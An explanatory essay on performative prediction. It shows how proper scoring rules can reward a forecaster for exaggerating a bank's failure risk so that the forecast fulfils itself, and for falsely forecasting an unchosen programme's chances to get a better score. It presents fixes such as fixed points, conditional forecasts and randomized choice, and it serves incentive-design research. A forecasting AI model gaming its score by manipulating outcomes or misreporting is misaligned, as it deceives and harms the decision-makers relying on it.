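*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper scoring rules can encourage experts to manipulate events when public forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* that a bank will fail frightens its customers, so that the true probability becomes 0.4 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 80% is accurate, because it makes the true probability 80%, and its expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A forecast of 100% makes failure 90% likely and has an expected score of 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10, which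 is better because lower Brier scores are better. The forecaster can therefore improve their expected score by exaggerating the danger, which also makes the failure more likely.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast like the 80% a fixed point because it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication. For yes-or-no questions, they show that other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, such as which of several ranges inflation will fall in. Even a fixed point may be undesirable. The 80% forecast is accurate, but the bank would have been only 40% likely to fail if the forecaster had published zero.

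Another reply is to forecast the result of each action the decision-maker could take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) takes this approach and scores the forecast for the action taken. For example, a model could forecast inflation both if the central bank raises interest rates and if it leaves them unchanged. The bank's response would then no longer make a good forecast look bad, as long as the forecast affects inflation only through the bank's decision.

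The forecasts for the other actions still go unscored, and a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose an agency will run whichever of two programmes has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 5%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the agency runs the first programme, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first has no chance, the agency runs the second, and the honest forecast of 5% gets a better expected score of 0.0475. Nobody discovers the false claim, because the first programme never runs.

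The agency can remove this incentive by choosing partly at random and dividing each score by the probability of choosing that programme. Every forecast then contributes equally to the expected total, whichever programme the forecaster prefers. The random choice also breaks the link between how severe a problem is and how the agency responds, so the difference between conditional forecasts becomes an estimate of the action's effect. But the agency would sometimes have to run the programme it expects to fail, and few central banks would set interest rates at random to test a forecaster.
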